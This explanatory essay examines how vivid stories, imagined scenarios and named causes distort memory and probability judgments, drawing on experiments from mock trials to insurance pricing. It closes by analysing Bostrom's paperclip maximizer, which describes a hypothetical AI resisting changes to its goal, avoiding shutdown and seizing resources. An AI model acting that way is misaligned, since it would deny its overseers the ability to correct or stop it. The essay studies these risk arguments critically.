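Reyes, Thompson and Bower tested this idea at Stanford in 1980 with a mock trial for drunk driving. Every participant read arguments for both sides, but only one side's arguments were vivid. In the pallid version of one prosecution argument, the driver knocked over a bowl as he left a party. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered across a white shag rug. The added details are barely relevant to how drunk he was, so the two versions are almost equally good evidence.

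According to publicdefenders.us' *Holy Guacamole, That Was Persuasive!*, participants listed the arguments and rated the likelihood of guilt straight after reading, and again 48 hours later. On the first day, it made little difference which side had the vivid arguments. Two days later, participants were more inclined to acquit if the defence had the vivid arguments. They remembered about as many arguments either way, but a larger share of those were vivid.

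Recall could explain this. Jurors who have just read the evidence can consider all of it, but two days later they can consider only what they remember. Taylor and Thompson's explanation, competition for attention, is less likely here because the jurors had read every argument and the imbalance arose when they forgot more of the dull ones. But the experiment shows only that memory and judgment shifted in the same direction, which could happen without one causing the other.

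### When recall does not explain the judgment

In 1986, Shedler and Manis had mock jurors read about a mother whose custody of her son was in dispute. They added vivid details to the arguments for one side, such as the boy's use of a Darth Vader toothbrush. These details affected both what jurors remembered and how they judged the mother. Shedler and Manis then used causal modelling, a form of mediation analysis, to estimate how much of the change in judgment came from the change in memory.

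For example, suppose vivid details on the mother's side raise her average rating as a parent by 1.5 points out of ten and lead jurors to remember two more of her arguments. If memory explains the whole increase, each extra argument remembered should raise her rating by 0.75 points. The researchers can check this among jurors who read the same version, because some will happen to remember more of her arguments than others. If jurors who remember two more rate her only 0.1 points higher, memory accounts for about 0.1 of the 1.5 points, and something else must account for the other 1.4.

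Shedler and Manis found that recall did not account for the effect on judgment. One explanation is that jurors form an opinion as they read. The toothbrush may make the mother seem caring as soon as a juror reads about it, and the juror can keep that impression without remembering the toothbrush. Memory should matter more when people form an opinion long after receiving the information.

The result could also reflect a poor measure of memory. Jurors may list arguments that played no part in their decision, which would weaken the correlation between recall and judgment. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) compared two measures of memory and found that people's judgments were unrelated to their recall of the original information, but were related to a measure based on material they generated themselves. Shedler and Manis's finding is therefore good evidence against the idea that people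 count up the arguments they can recall, but weaker evidence that memory played no part.

### Product reviews a day later

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, separated the effect of memory from other differences between stories and statistics by questioning the same people twice. The 2022 draft describes the main experiment, which had a final sample of 985 participants. Participants learned about three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews that were either positive or negative, and estimated the probability that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the right answer was 50% until they learned more.

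Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. One statistic was that four out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. Each story gave the rating from one randomly chosen review, with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a rude waiter served a customer called Justin stale-looking fish and sushi rolls that fell apart, and Justin left the restaurant determined never to return.

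These two examples are unusually well matched. If a product has many reviews, the best estimate of the share that are positive is the number of positive reviews seen plus one, divided by the total number seen plus two. Four positive reviews out of 13 give 5/15 and Justin's single negative review gives 1/3, both of which are 33%. Other statistics were stronger or weaker than this one. On average, the statistics should have moved estimates by 22.0 percentage points, and the ratings in the stories should have moved them by 18.7.

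No formula determines how much the stale fish should add to Justin's rating. Graeber and colleagues avoided this problem by treating participants' first estimates as a measure of how informative they found each story or statistic. A day later, they asked for the estimates again without giving any new information, so any change had to come from memory. Participants knew they would need the information the next day, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

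| Information | Average effect at once | Average effect a day later | Remembered its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

In the published article, a statistic's effect on belief faded by 73% in a day and a story's by only 32%, a difference known as the story-statistic gap. The gap also appeared when the researchers compared stories and statistics that had moved estimates equally far at first. Excluding people who moved their estimate in the wrong direction after a statistic could have exaggerated the statistic's initial effect, but all the exclusions at that stage removed only 50 of 1,035 people, too few to explain such a large difference.

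Most of the fading seems to come from people forgetting the information altogether. If the 27% who remembered a statistic had kept their original estimates and everyone else had gone back to 50%, the average effect would have fallen from 20.6 points to 5.6, which matches the observed drop. The same calculation for stories gives 11.2 points, close to the actual 12.3. Graeber and colleagues likewise found almost no gap between stories and statistics among people who correctly remembered the type and direction of the information.

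The story lost about a third of its effect overnight, while the statistic lost almost three-quarters. If the correct responses are 18.7 points for the stories and 22.0 for the statistics, participants gave both too little weight on the second day, especially the statistics. Reminding them of the statistics would have corrected more of the error than persuading them to ignore the stories.

A diner who hears conflicting reports about a restaurant could change their mind overnight because statistics lose influence faster than stories. Suppose a favourable statistic would raise the diner's estimate of the chance of a good meal from 50% to 80%, and a negative story would lower it from 50% to 30%. If the two effects add up, the estimate after hearing both is 60%. A day later, 27% of the statistic's 30-point effect remains, or 8.1 points, along with 68% of the story's 20-point effect, or 13.6 points.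 The average diner now puts the chance at 44.5% and may decide to eat elsewhere. A statistic needs to start with about 2.5 times the story's influence to still outweigh it after a day. Nobody in the main experiment received both kinds of information about the same product, so it did not test whether the effects add up in this way.

### Why stories are easier to remember

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a model of two kinds of memory. Semantic memory stores exact facts, such as "four out of 13". Anyone who retrieves such a fact can work out the same estimate as before. Few participants seem to have done so, since only 7% recalled the exact statistic. Episodic memory stores experiences, such as reading about Justin's dinner, which people recall only when something prompts them.

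In the experiment, the prompt was the question about the restaurant, which could bring to mind Justin's dinner or other memories, including information about the other two products. A memory is more likely to come back if it resembles the prompt, but less likely if many other memories also resemble the prompt, an effect psychologists call interference. People who retrieve the right memory use it in their estimate. If they retrieve an irrelevant one, they have no relevant information and return to 50%.

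In a simplified version, the chance of retrieving a memory is its share of the total similarity to the prompt. Suppose the story has a similarity of 6 to a question about a restaurant, because fish and waiters are associated with restaurants, and the statistic has a similarity of 1.5, because "four out of 13" could be about anything. Competing memories add 0.5 to the total for each product in the experiment.

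| Products | Chance of recalling the story | Chance of recalling the statistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 6 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |

Graeber and colleagues tested this prediction by increasing the number of products from one to three and then six, and the gap between stories and statistics did grow. When they made the stories more alike, the stories' effects faded faster. A person who reads about six disappointing sushi dinners may remember the stale fish but not which restaurant served it. Making the products more alike weakened the next-day effects of both stories and statistics, presumably because people found it harder to match the information to the right product.

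The evidence on similarity to the prompt is less consistent. In the 2022 draft, experiments that varied a related kind of similarity gave mixed or weak results. In the published article, people recalled a story better when its content was more similar to the prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers asked people who received a statistic to imagine a typical review. This did not change their immediate estimates, but it increased the statistic's effect the next day. The imagined review contained no new evidence, so it probably helped by making the statistic easier to retrieve. This suggests that vivid details can reduce error when they help people remember good evidence. In their 2023 policy brief, *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber and colleagues advise accompanying statistics with relevant anecdotes and presenting statistics close to when people will act on them.

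Emotional interest seems to matter less for memory than context does. When everything in a story fitted the reviewer's rating, as in Justin's case, 61% of people remembered its type and direction. The figure was 55% when the story mixed good and bad details, and 49% when its content was neutral. For statistics it was only 27%, well below even the neutral stories. People spent a median of 42 seconds reading stories and 32 seconds reading statistics, but reading time barely predicted how well the effect lasted.

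These results support the idea that memory can give concrete cases an advantage. So does Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, in which vividness tended to have larger effects where people recalled more. But Reyes and colleagues' trial tests vividness itself more closely, since Graeber and colleagues compared cases with statistics.

### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

Two of the same economists later studied what happens when a story is corrected. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated what percentage of analysts had a favourable opinion of each of four imaginary companies. The starting estimate was again 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short account of the analyst's reasons. They had an even chance of later learning that the recommendation was about a different company, in which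 case they should have returned to 50%.

They almost did so after a bare recommendation, which left their estimates 1.3 points from 50% on average. After a recommendation with a story, their estimates remained 4.2 points away. The 2.9-point difference is small, but the experiment has an advantage over most comparisons of vivid and pallid information, because both versions have the same evidential weight, zero, once participants know that the information is about another company.

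Inattention is unlikely to explain the result. The effect persisted when the correction was on the same screen as the final question, and when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction. In another version, participants learned that the information was irrelevant before they saw it, and the story still moved their estimates by 3.1 points more than the bare recommendation. The effect was somewhat larger when the information was delivered by video instead of text, though the difference could be due to chance.

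Musolff and colleagues think that a story changes people's starting point. An account of a company's excellent managers may bring other well-run companies to mind, which makes a high rating seem more normal. Participants who learn that the account is irrelevant can discard the analyst's recommendation, but they may not notice that their starting point has changed or know how to change it back. In an experiment with 1,000 people, participants rated the clarity of their mental picture of the company 3.7 out of 7 after an irrelevant story, compared with 3.0 after a bare recommendation. They also described the company aloud while software measured the emotional tone of their voices. The difference in tone between good and bad news was about twice as large after stories.

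#### Emotionally neutral versions

Another experiment, with 750 people, replaced the persuasive accounts with neutral ones. The analyst still gave a positive or negative recommendation, but then added only neutral details, such as that the company made software and had offices in several places. These accounts moved estimates by only 0.9 points more than a recommendation alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

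Musolff and colleagues conclude that neutral wording eliminates the effect, but their data do not establish this. The margin of error for the neutral stories extends up to 2.4 points, which equals the estimated effect of the persuasive stories in the text version of the main experiment. The two estimates differ by 1.5 points, and their reported margins of error imply a p-value of about 0.14 for that difference. Neutral stories may well have less effect, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

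The persuasive and neutral accounts also differed in more than emotion. Only the persuasive ones gave reasons to think well or badly of a company, such as the quality of its leadership. They weren't especially vivid, either. One praised managers for their "vision and operational discipline", which is hard to picture.

People were also more confident after irrelevant stories (41.6 out of 100) than after bare recommendations (37.6). Musolff and colleagues suggest that some of the influence is unconscious. Among people who said they had not used the irrelevant story, estimates still moved by about one point, but the difference from a bare recommendation was not significant by the usual standard. Most of the effect came from people who said the story had influenced them, so many participants seem to have known about this influence without being able to correct for it fully.

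Musolff and colleagues ran the whole experiment in a single session, so it doesn't show how long a corrected story keeps influencing people. The effect might fade within a day, or it might grow if people forget the correction but remember the story.

### From one day to several years

The results of these experiments can't simply be extended to an example that someone remembers for years. If a story lost 32% of its remaining effect every day, only 7% would be left after a week, and Justin's bad dinner would soon have almost no influence. Forgetting usually slows with time, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but two measurements a day apart can't show how quickly forgetting slows.

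Famous examples also differ from the stories in these experiments because people hear and retell them many times. Someone who hears about the brother-in-law's Volvo at a party may repeat the story whenever a friend wants to buy a car, and each retelling can help people remember it. Repetition can also help people remember a statistic, such as the familiar claim that half of marriages end in divorce. People may therefore remember a famous example more because it is repeated often than because it is vivid.

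The vivid examples that people remember after years are a biased sample of all those they have heard. Anyone who starts with a famous example leaves out the many vivid stories that people forgot, and will overestimate how well vividness preserves a memory. Graeber and colleagues avoided this bias by assigning stories to people at random and counting the stories those people forgot.

A memory that lasts may also change. *Memory Distortions Develop Over Time* describes a study that compared college students' recollections of hearing the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial with what they had reported three days after it. After 15 months, 50% of the recollections were highly accurate, but after 32 months only 29% were. The students were recalling their own circumstances, so these figures may not apply to memories of a story's content. Still, someone who remembers the Volvo for years may forget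 that the story was second-hand, or come to believe there were several such cars.

Remembering an example also doesn't mean relying on it. In the review experiment, people had no other information about the products, and only about 1.5% mentioned the estimate they had given the day before. A car buyer who compared the repair records carefully may remember choosing the Volvo long after forgetting the figures. That buyer can describe the brother-in-law's broken transmission in detail without giving it any weight. The story is more likely to mislead a buyer who never reached a conclusion and, years later, has to form an opinion from whatever comes to mind.

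## Does imagining a detailed scenario make it seem more likely?

A car buyer can check the story of one bad Volvo against repair records. But when a forecaster describes how two countries might fight their first war, or how a new kind of reactor might fail for the first time, people have no statistics to check the description against. Researchers can then test for distortion by seeing whether people judge an event more probable after picturing it.

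Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that people judge the probability of a unique event by constructing scenarios, or stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems probable if many scenarios come to mind or one is especially compelling, and nearly impossible if no reasonable one does. This is the availability heuristic applied to imagination instead of memory, and it can mislead when something unrelated to an event's probability makes the scenario easy to picture. Their example was a film about an accidental nuclear war, which probably left many viewers feeling that such a war was more likely.

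### Picturing an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the year, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record.

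Earlier researchers had thought that people need to explain an event before it seems more likely, because an explanation creates new causal connections. Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and this made no difference.

Carroll's experiment is a cleaner test than comparing an anecdote with a statistic, because picturing a Carter victory is not evidence that Carter will win. Still, a student who pictures Carter winning the South may remember real polls from Southern states, and so collect evidence for only one side. Some students may also have taken the instruction as a hint about the answer Carroll wanted.

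Similar results soon followed. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) describes experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, since imagining an evening of films may just make cable more attractive.

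Sherman and his colleagues then tested events that are hard to imagine. Some participants imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others tried to imagine symptoms that are difficult to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the disease, imagining the familiar symptoms made it seem more likely, and struggling to imagine the obscure ones made it seem less likely. A hint from the experimenter can't easily explain this difference, because both groups had the same instruction to imagine the disease. Asking people to picture a danger can therefore make it seem less likely if it is too technical or strange for them to imagine.

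Sherman and colleagues list six earlier papers in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely, so the finding does not depend on a single experiment. But several of those papers share authors, and all appeared decades before psychologists began to register their study plans in advance.

A story can still affect people's judgment when they are given a probability. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) had people read a doctor's probability estimate for a hypothetical operation. The number was the same for everyone, but some read positive reasons for it and others read negative ones. Those who read positive reasons were more optimistic. If the doctor had already taken the reasons into account, these readers were counting them twice.

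### The conjunction rule

A scenario joins several events together, and each one that a writer adds can only make the whole less probable or leave it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a catastrophic flood occurs in 20 of 1,000 equally likely versions of next year, and an earthquake causes it in six of those 20. The probability of a flood is then 2%, and the probability of a flood caused by an earthquake is 0.6%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every year with a flood caused by an earthquake is also a year with a flood. Adding uncertain steps to a story quickly makes it less likely. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, a five-step story has a 33% chance of coming true, and a ten-step story has an 11% chance.

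People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Wong, Cheng and Feldman repeated the test with 1,032 people in a preregistered study, and the results for Linda again supported Tversky and Kahneman. But people judge Linda by resemblance, as they did the argumentative man who sounded like a lawyer.

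Their study of forecasts is more relevant to this question. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. Some people estimated how likely an outcome was, and others estimated how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means, which are averages less affected by a few very high guesses.

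| Judges | Outcome | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California) |
| Forecasters | A complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (a Russian invasion of Poland) |
| Forecasters | A 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (a dramatic rise in oil prices) |

On average, forecasters who judged the chance of an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who judged the chance of a diplomatic break for any reason. No forecaster judged both, so none contradicted themselves, but the two averages can't both be right. The group that didn't read about Poland may have made the mistake. If the true chance of a break was 0.6%, largely because of the danger of an invasion, the forecasters who read the scenario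 were closer to the truth.

Tversky and Kahneman thought a hypothetical cause misleads people because they find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an invasion and a 30% chance that an invasion would lead to a break in diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.3%. A forecaster who has just considered the 30% may not adjust down far enough from that figure.

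They tested the importance of the causal link with a question about a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the corresponding mistake. "Over 55" is not a vivid detail, and the forecasters didn't read about tanks or burning embassies either. The students were responding to how well the two facts fitted together, and a detailed scenario may influence people through the same coherence, whether or not they can picture it.

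In another problem, students ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the figure rose to 50%. Not every added cause has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the one people would have thought of anyway. They suggest that the effect was smaller in the oil question because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. On this account, a scenario is most persuasive when it describes a way the event could happen that people had overlooked, which is also when they have most to learn from it.

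Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to assess probability, partly because scenarios favour outcomes that result from a chain of likely steps. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, makes a convincing story of success. The plan has about a 40% chance of failing, but no single story of failure looks likely because each step has only a 5% chance of going wrong.

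### The price of a named danger

*Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found similar inconsistencies in people's hypothetical choices about insurance. *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004) reports that, for a flight to London, participants in that study would pay an average of $14.12 for $100,000 of life insurance that covered only terrorism. They would pay an average of $12.13 for the same amount of insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

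The prices people offered don't directly measure how likely they thought an attack was, because the word "terrorism" may have frightened them into offering more without changing their estimate. Even so, a traveller who fears terrorism gets the same protection from the cheaper policy, which covers "any cause". Offering more for the terrorism policy would make sense only to someone who suspected that "any cause" had exceptions in the small print. That suspicion isn't absurd, since insurers commonly exclude acts of war.

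People also offered to pay $89.10 for insurance covering hospital treatment for disease, $69.55 for accidents and only $41.53 for treatment for any reason. The offers for the two narrower policies add up to $158.65, almost four times the offer for the policy that covers everything they do. "Disease" and "accident" are barely more vivid than "any reason", so imagery is a poor explanation for such a large difference. The words may have prompted people to think of more reasons for going to hospital.

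### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed that idea in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person brings to mind for it. For two competing descriptions:

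judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description of an event means naming some of the ways the event could happen. This usually increases the description's support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes them take familiar ones more seriously. Unpacking an event should therefore raise its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative should lower it. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions.

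Suppose an engineer is judging whether a bridge will open late. With no details, the engineer's support is 2 for "late" and 8 for "on time". Naming strikes, bad weather and missing permits raises the support for "late" to 4.5. Naming the spare weeks in the schedule, a second contractor and parts that have already arrived raises the support for "on time" to 12.

| What someone describes in detail | Support for "late" | Support for "on time" | Judged probability of delay |
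|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Ways to be late | 4.5 | 8 | 36% |
| Ways to be on time | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both | 4.5 | 12 | 27% |

The bridge is the same in every row, and the theory doesn't identify any of the four answers as correct. The engineer's 20% may be too low because strikes didn't come to mind. Listing every way the bridge could be late, without any of the ways it could be on time, might correct that error but make the estimate too high.

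Researchers have since reported the effect in many areas. Karmarkar (2022) cites studies in which listing causes or pathways made people judge outcomes such as deadly natural events, a patient's survival and product failures more likely. But in some experiments, naming typical examples of a category had no effect, and naming unusual ones lowered its judged probability. People may already think of typical examples when they hear the category's name, while an unusual example may draw their attention to an unlikely possibility.

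Giving a separate probability for each pathway can also reverse the effect, making the outcome seem less likely. In an example from *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024), people learn that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection. Those who also learn the separate chances of infection from each kind of flea, such as 10% and 8%, judge infection less likely, even though the total is still 58%. The researchers who discovered this effect found it in 13 experiments and thought the small numbers made the outcome seem unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low estimates, perhaps because they misread the numbers. A risk report that breaks a danger down into many small probabilities should therefore state the total clearly.

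### Dangers that nobody names

If naming a cause makes people give it more weight, they will tend to give unnamed causes too little. Insurers made both errors with terrorism, first giving it too little weight and then too much. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that before September 2001, American insurers typically covered property against every cause of damage that the policy did not exclude. They did not exclude terrorism, so they covered it for almost nothing and set aside no reserves for it, even though a bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 had killed six people and cost insurers $725 million. The 2001 attacks led to insured losses of about $40 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their standard policies, and some customers could not buy separate cover at any price.

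Kunreuther and Pauly describe a way to price such policies that allows for the unknown. The insurer adds the probability of a loss from causes it can list, pK, to the probability of a loss from causes it has not identified, pU:

P = pK + pU

It estimates pU from past losses that did not come from any listed cause. This keeps the unnamed causes from being left out, but a short record is a poor guide to rare disasters. A disaster with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not happening in any given decade, so an insurer who looked back over ten years without one might put pU near zero.

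A new scenario can also replace an old one without making people think more broadly. Fox suggests in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, people may have worried too much about another bomb there and too little about other kinds of attack, such as a hijacking. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this in 1973, writing that constructing one scenario may keep people from thinking of others, especially ones that end differently.

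The natural remedy is to describe the other outcomes too. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) cite a study by Hirt and Markman in which explaining alternative outcomes helped correct people's judgments of likelihood. The order may matter. In a study by Hoch, cited in the same paper, people gave reasons why an event might happen and why it might not, and the side they considered first had more influence. A committee could reduce this problem by having half its members start with each side.

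Fox describes another remedy, thinking about a whole class of events instead of one story. A nervous passenger can easily imagine in detail that the man in the next seat has hidden a ceramic knife in his bag. The passenger might instead consider that more than 20,000 domestic flights leave American airports every day, so if a hijacking does occur today, the chance that it will be on this flight is only about 1 in 20,000. This works well for flights, but an event with no precedent may not belong to any obvious class.

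### Scenarios about the reader's own life

Most scenarios describe what could happen to somebody else. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested software that helps people write about how an event would affect them personally. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. Language models then write the beginning of a story, predict how the event would affect the participant, and suggest a few words at a time as the participant continues the story.

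In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, some participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, which the story attributed to cuts in training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same general issue, and another used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the software's advantage in standard deviations.

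| Topic | Comparison | Felt closeness of the risk | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Closeness is part of Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness, so the third column mainly confirms that the software made the risks more vivid. The fourth column is more informative. Writing about a delayed appointment made the cuts feel much closer than writing about a celebrity did, but it hardly changed support for science funding. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more, perhaps because they were learning something. For satellite security, a similarly large increase in closeness came with much more support, so closeness alone doesn't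 reliably predict whether a scenario will persuade people.

The results also don't show that personal stories made the events seem more probable. Ashkinaze and colleagues focused on closeness and policy support, and a person may want to protect satellites after realising how much an attack would disrupt their week, without thinking an attack more likely. The expert's story about science funding differed from the software's stories in more than point of view. The expert's story was about a girl whose cancer an immunotherapy had cured, while the software's stories were about what happens when funding falls.

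### Pairing stories with estimates

If scenarios help people notice neglected dangers but mislead them about probability, one solution is to have someone other than the scenario writers estimate the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for the most advanced AI systems, whose potential harms mostly have no precedent. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

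The proposal extends an existing exercise. The American government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, set off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday, in a light wind from the south-west. These details let an insurer work out which customers are in the path of the dust. They would hinder an estimate of probability, since the chance of an attack at that corner at that hour is practically zero, but the government asks only about losses.

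Carpenter and his colleagues want underwriters to estimate both the probability of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause. Their mathematical model builds on a standard description of insurance losses, in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. If a type of catastrophe occurs on average once in 200 years and costs $60 billion, the expected loss is $300 million a year. The model also divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves catastrophes from the third group to the second, where underwriters can estimate their probability and size. In the model, under certain assumptions about costs, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. Carpenter and his colleagues think it could also restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters would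 have to assign a probability to each frightening story.

They recommend "thick" narratives that detail causes and the measures that might limit the damage. Such narratives should help with estimating losses and finding safeguards, but causal detail also misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Having different people write and underwrite the scenarios keeps underwriters from becoming attached to a story they wrote themselves. They still have to read it, though, and the forecasters in Istanbul were misled by a scenario about Poland that they had not written.

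Underwriters could reduce the danger by estimating the probability of a broad type of event before they read any story about it. For the Atlanta bomb, they would estimate the chance of any radioactive attack on an American city in the coming year. They could then use the story to estimate the damage, treating it as one of many forms such an attack might take. They would also need to check for overlap, because three stories about the same attack in different cities describe a single kind of risk. And they would need to leave some probability for catastrophes that nobody on the writing team has thought of.

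## What can the paperclip maximizer show about AI risk?

The paperclip maximizer specifies only an AI system, a goal and an outcome, whereas the Atlanta bomb scenario gave insurers a street corner, an hour and a wind direction. Under the conjunction rule, adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable and usually makes it less so. The paperclip maximizer has no date, place or named people, so it loses less probability this way than most scenarios do, but its steps still need support.

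### Bostrom's example and its later versions

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), uses paperclips in two examples about superintelligence, which it defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first example is meant to show that such a mind need not have human motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

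Bostrom called his paper a cartoonish sketch. Despite the paperclip example, he concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Readers who accept the example can therefore still disagree about what to do.

In a March 2003 mailing list post, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, mentioned an AI devoted to making paperclips. It is unclear which of them thought of the example first. According to the wiki article *Squiggle Maximizer*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, they also drew different lessons from it. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose internal workings settled on a goal that its developers didn't intend and that looks arbitrary to people,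 not one that follows an instruction to make paperclips too literally, as many readers imagine. His "paperclips" are tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy this goal, hence the new name "squiggle maximizer".

The two versions require different precautions. Programmers who write down the wrong goal can try to write a better one, but even a perfect instruction may not help if a system can develop a goal that nobody wrote down. The popular image of a runaway paperclip factory fits the first problem much better than the second, so it has poor vividness congruency with Yudkowsky's argument.

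Other versions give the AI a different goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculating the digits of pi forever. An AI trying to solve a mathematical problem might turn all available matter into computers, and one trying to eliminate cancer might kill everyone who could get it. These goals range from pointless to admirable, but the outcome is equally bad.

### The premises under the story

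The argument that AI is dangerous starts from the assumption that somebody builds a superintelligence, and it depends on four further premises. The paperclip maximizer illustrates only two of them.

| Premise | What the example illustrates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability does not fix goals | A brilliant system with a pointless goal is conceivable | Which goals real training methods produce |
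| Many goals make resources and self-preservation useful | Even a harmless-sounding goal can be a reason to take matter and avoid shutdown | Whether a real system would pursue its goal without limit |
| The system might be given, or might learn, a wrong goal | Nothing, since the story assumes the mistake | How likely the mistake is, and whether tests would reveal it |
| People might fail to stop it | Nothing, since the story assumes they fail | How soon people would notice, and what they could do |

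*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be extremely clever at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would recognise that paperclips don't matter much, a system could be a superb planner without being rational in that sense.

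This is a claim about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) uses the paperclip maximizer to support it, because the idea of such an AI seems logically consistent. Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human values. That is a claim about engineering, and imagining a paperclip maximizer doesn't support it.

Bostrom calls the second premise the instrumental convergence thesis. A system is more likely to achieve a goal for the future if it survives and keeps that goal. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the maximizer as a system that always chooses the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. It would therefore seek matter and energy and do whatever science helped it use them, and human bodies are made of matter it could use. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a system that might change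 its own goal to make its promises credible to others. The thesis describes a tendency but doesn't establish how strong that tendency would be in a real system.

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much the example should change a reader's mind. Each one assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence and that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Before the example | After it |
|---|---|---|
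| Capability does not fix goals | 50% | 95% |
| A wrong goal would make it useful to take resources people need and resist shutdown | 60% | 60% |
| The system has such a goal | 30% | 30% |
| People fail to stop it | 40% | 40% |
| All four | 3.6% | 6.8% |

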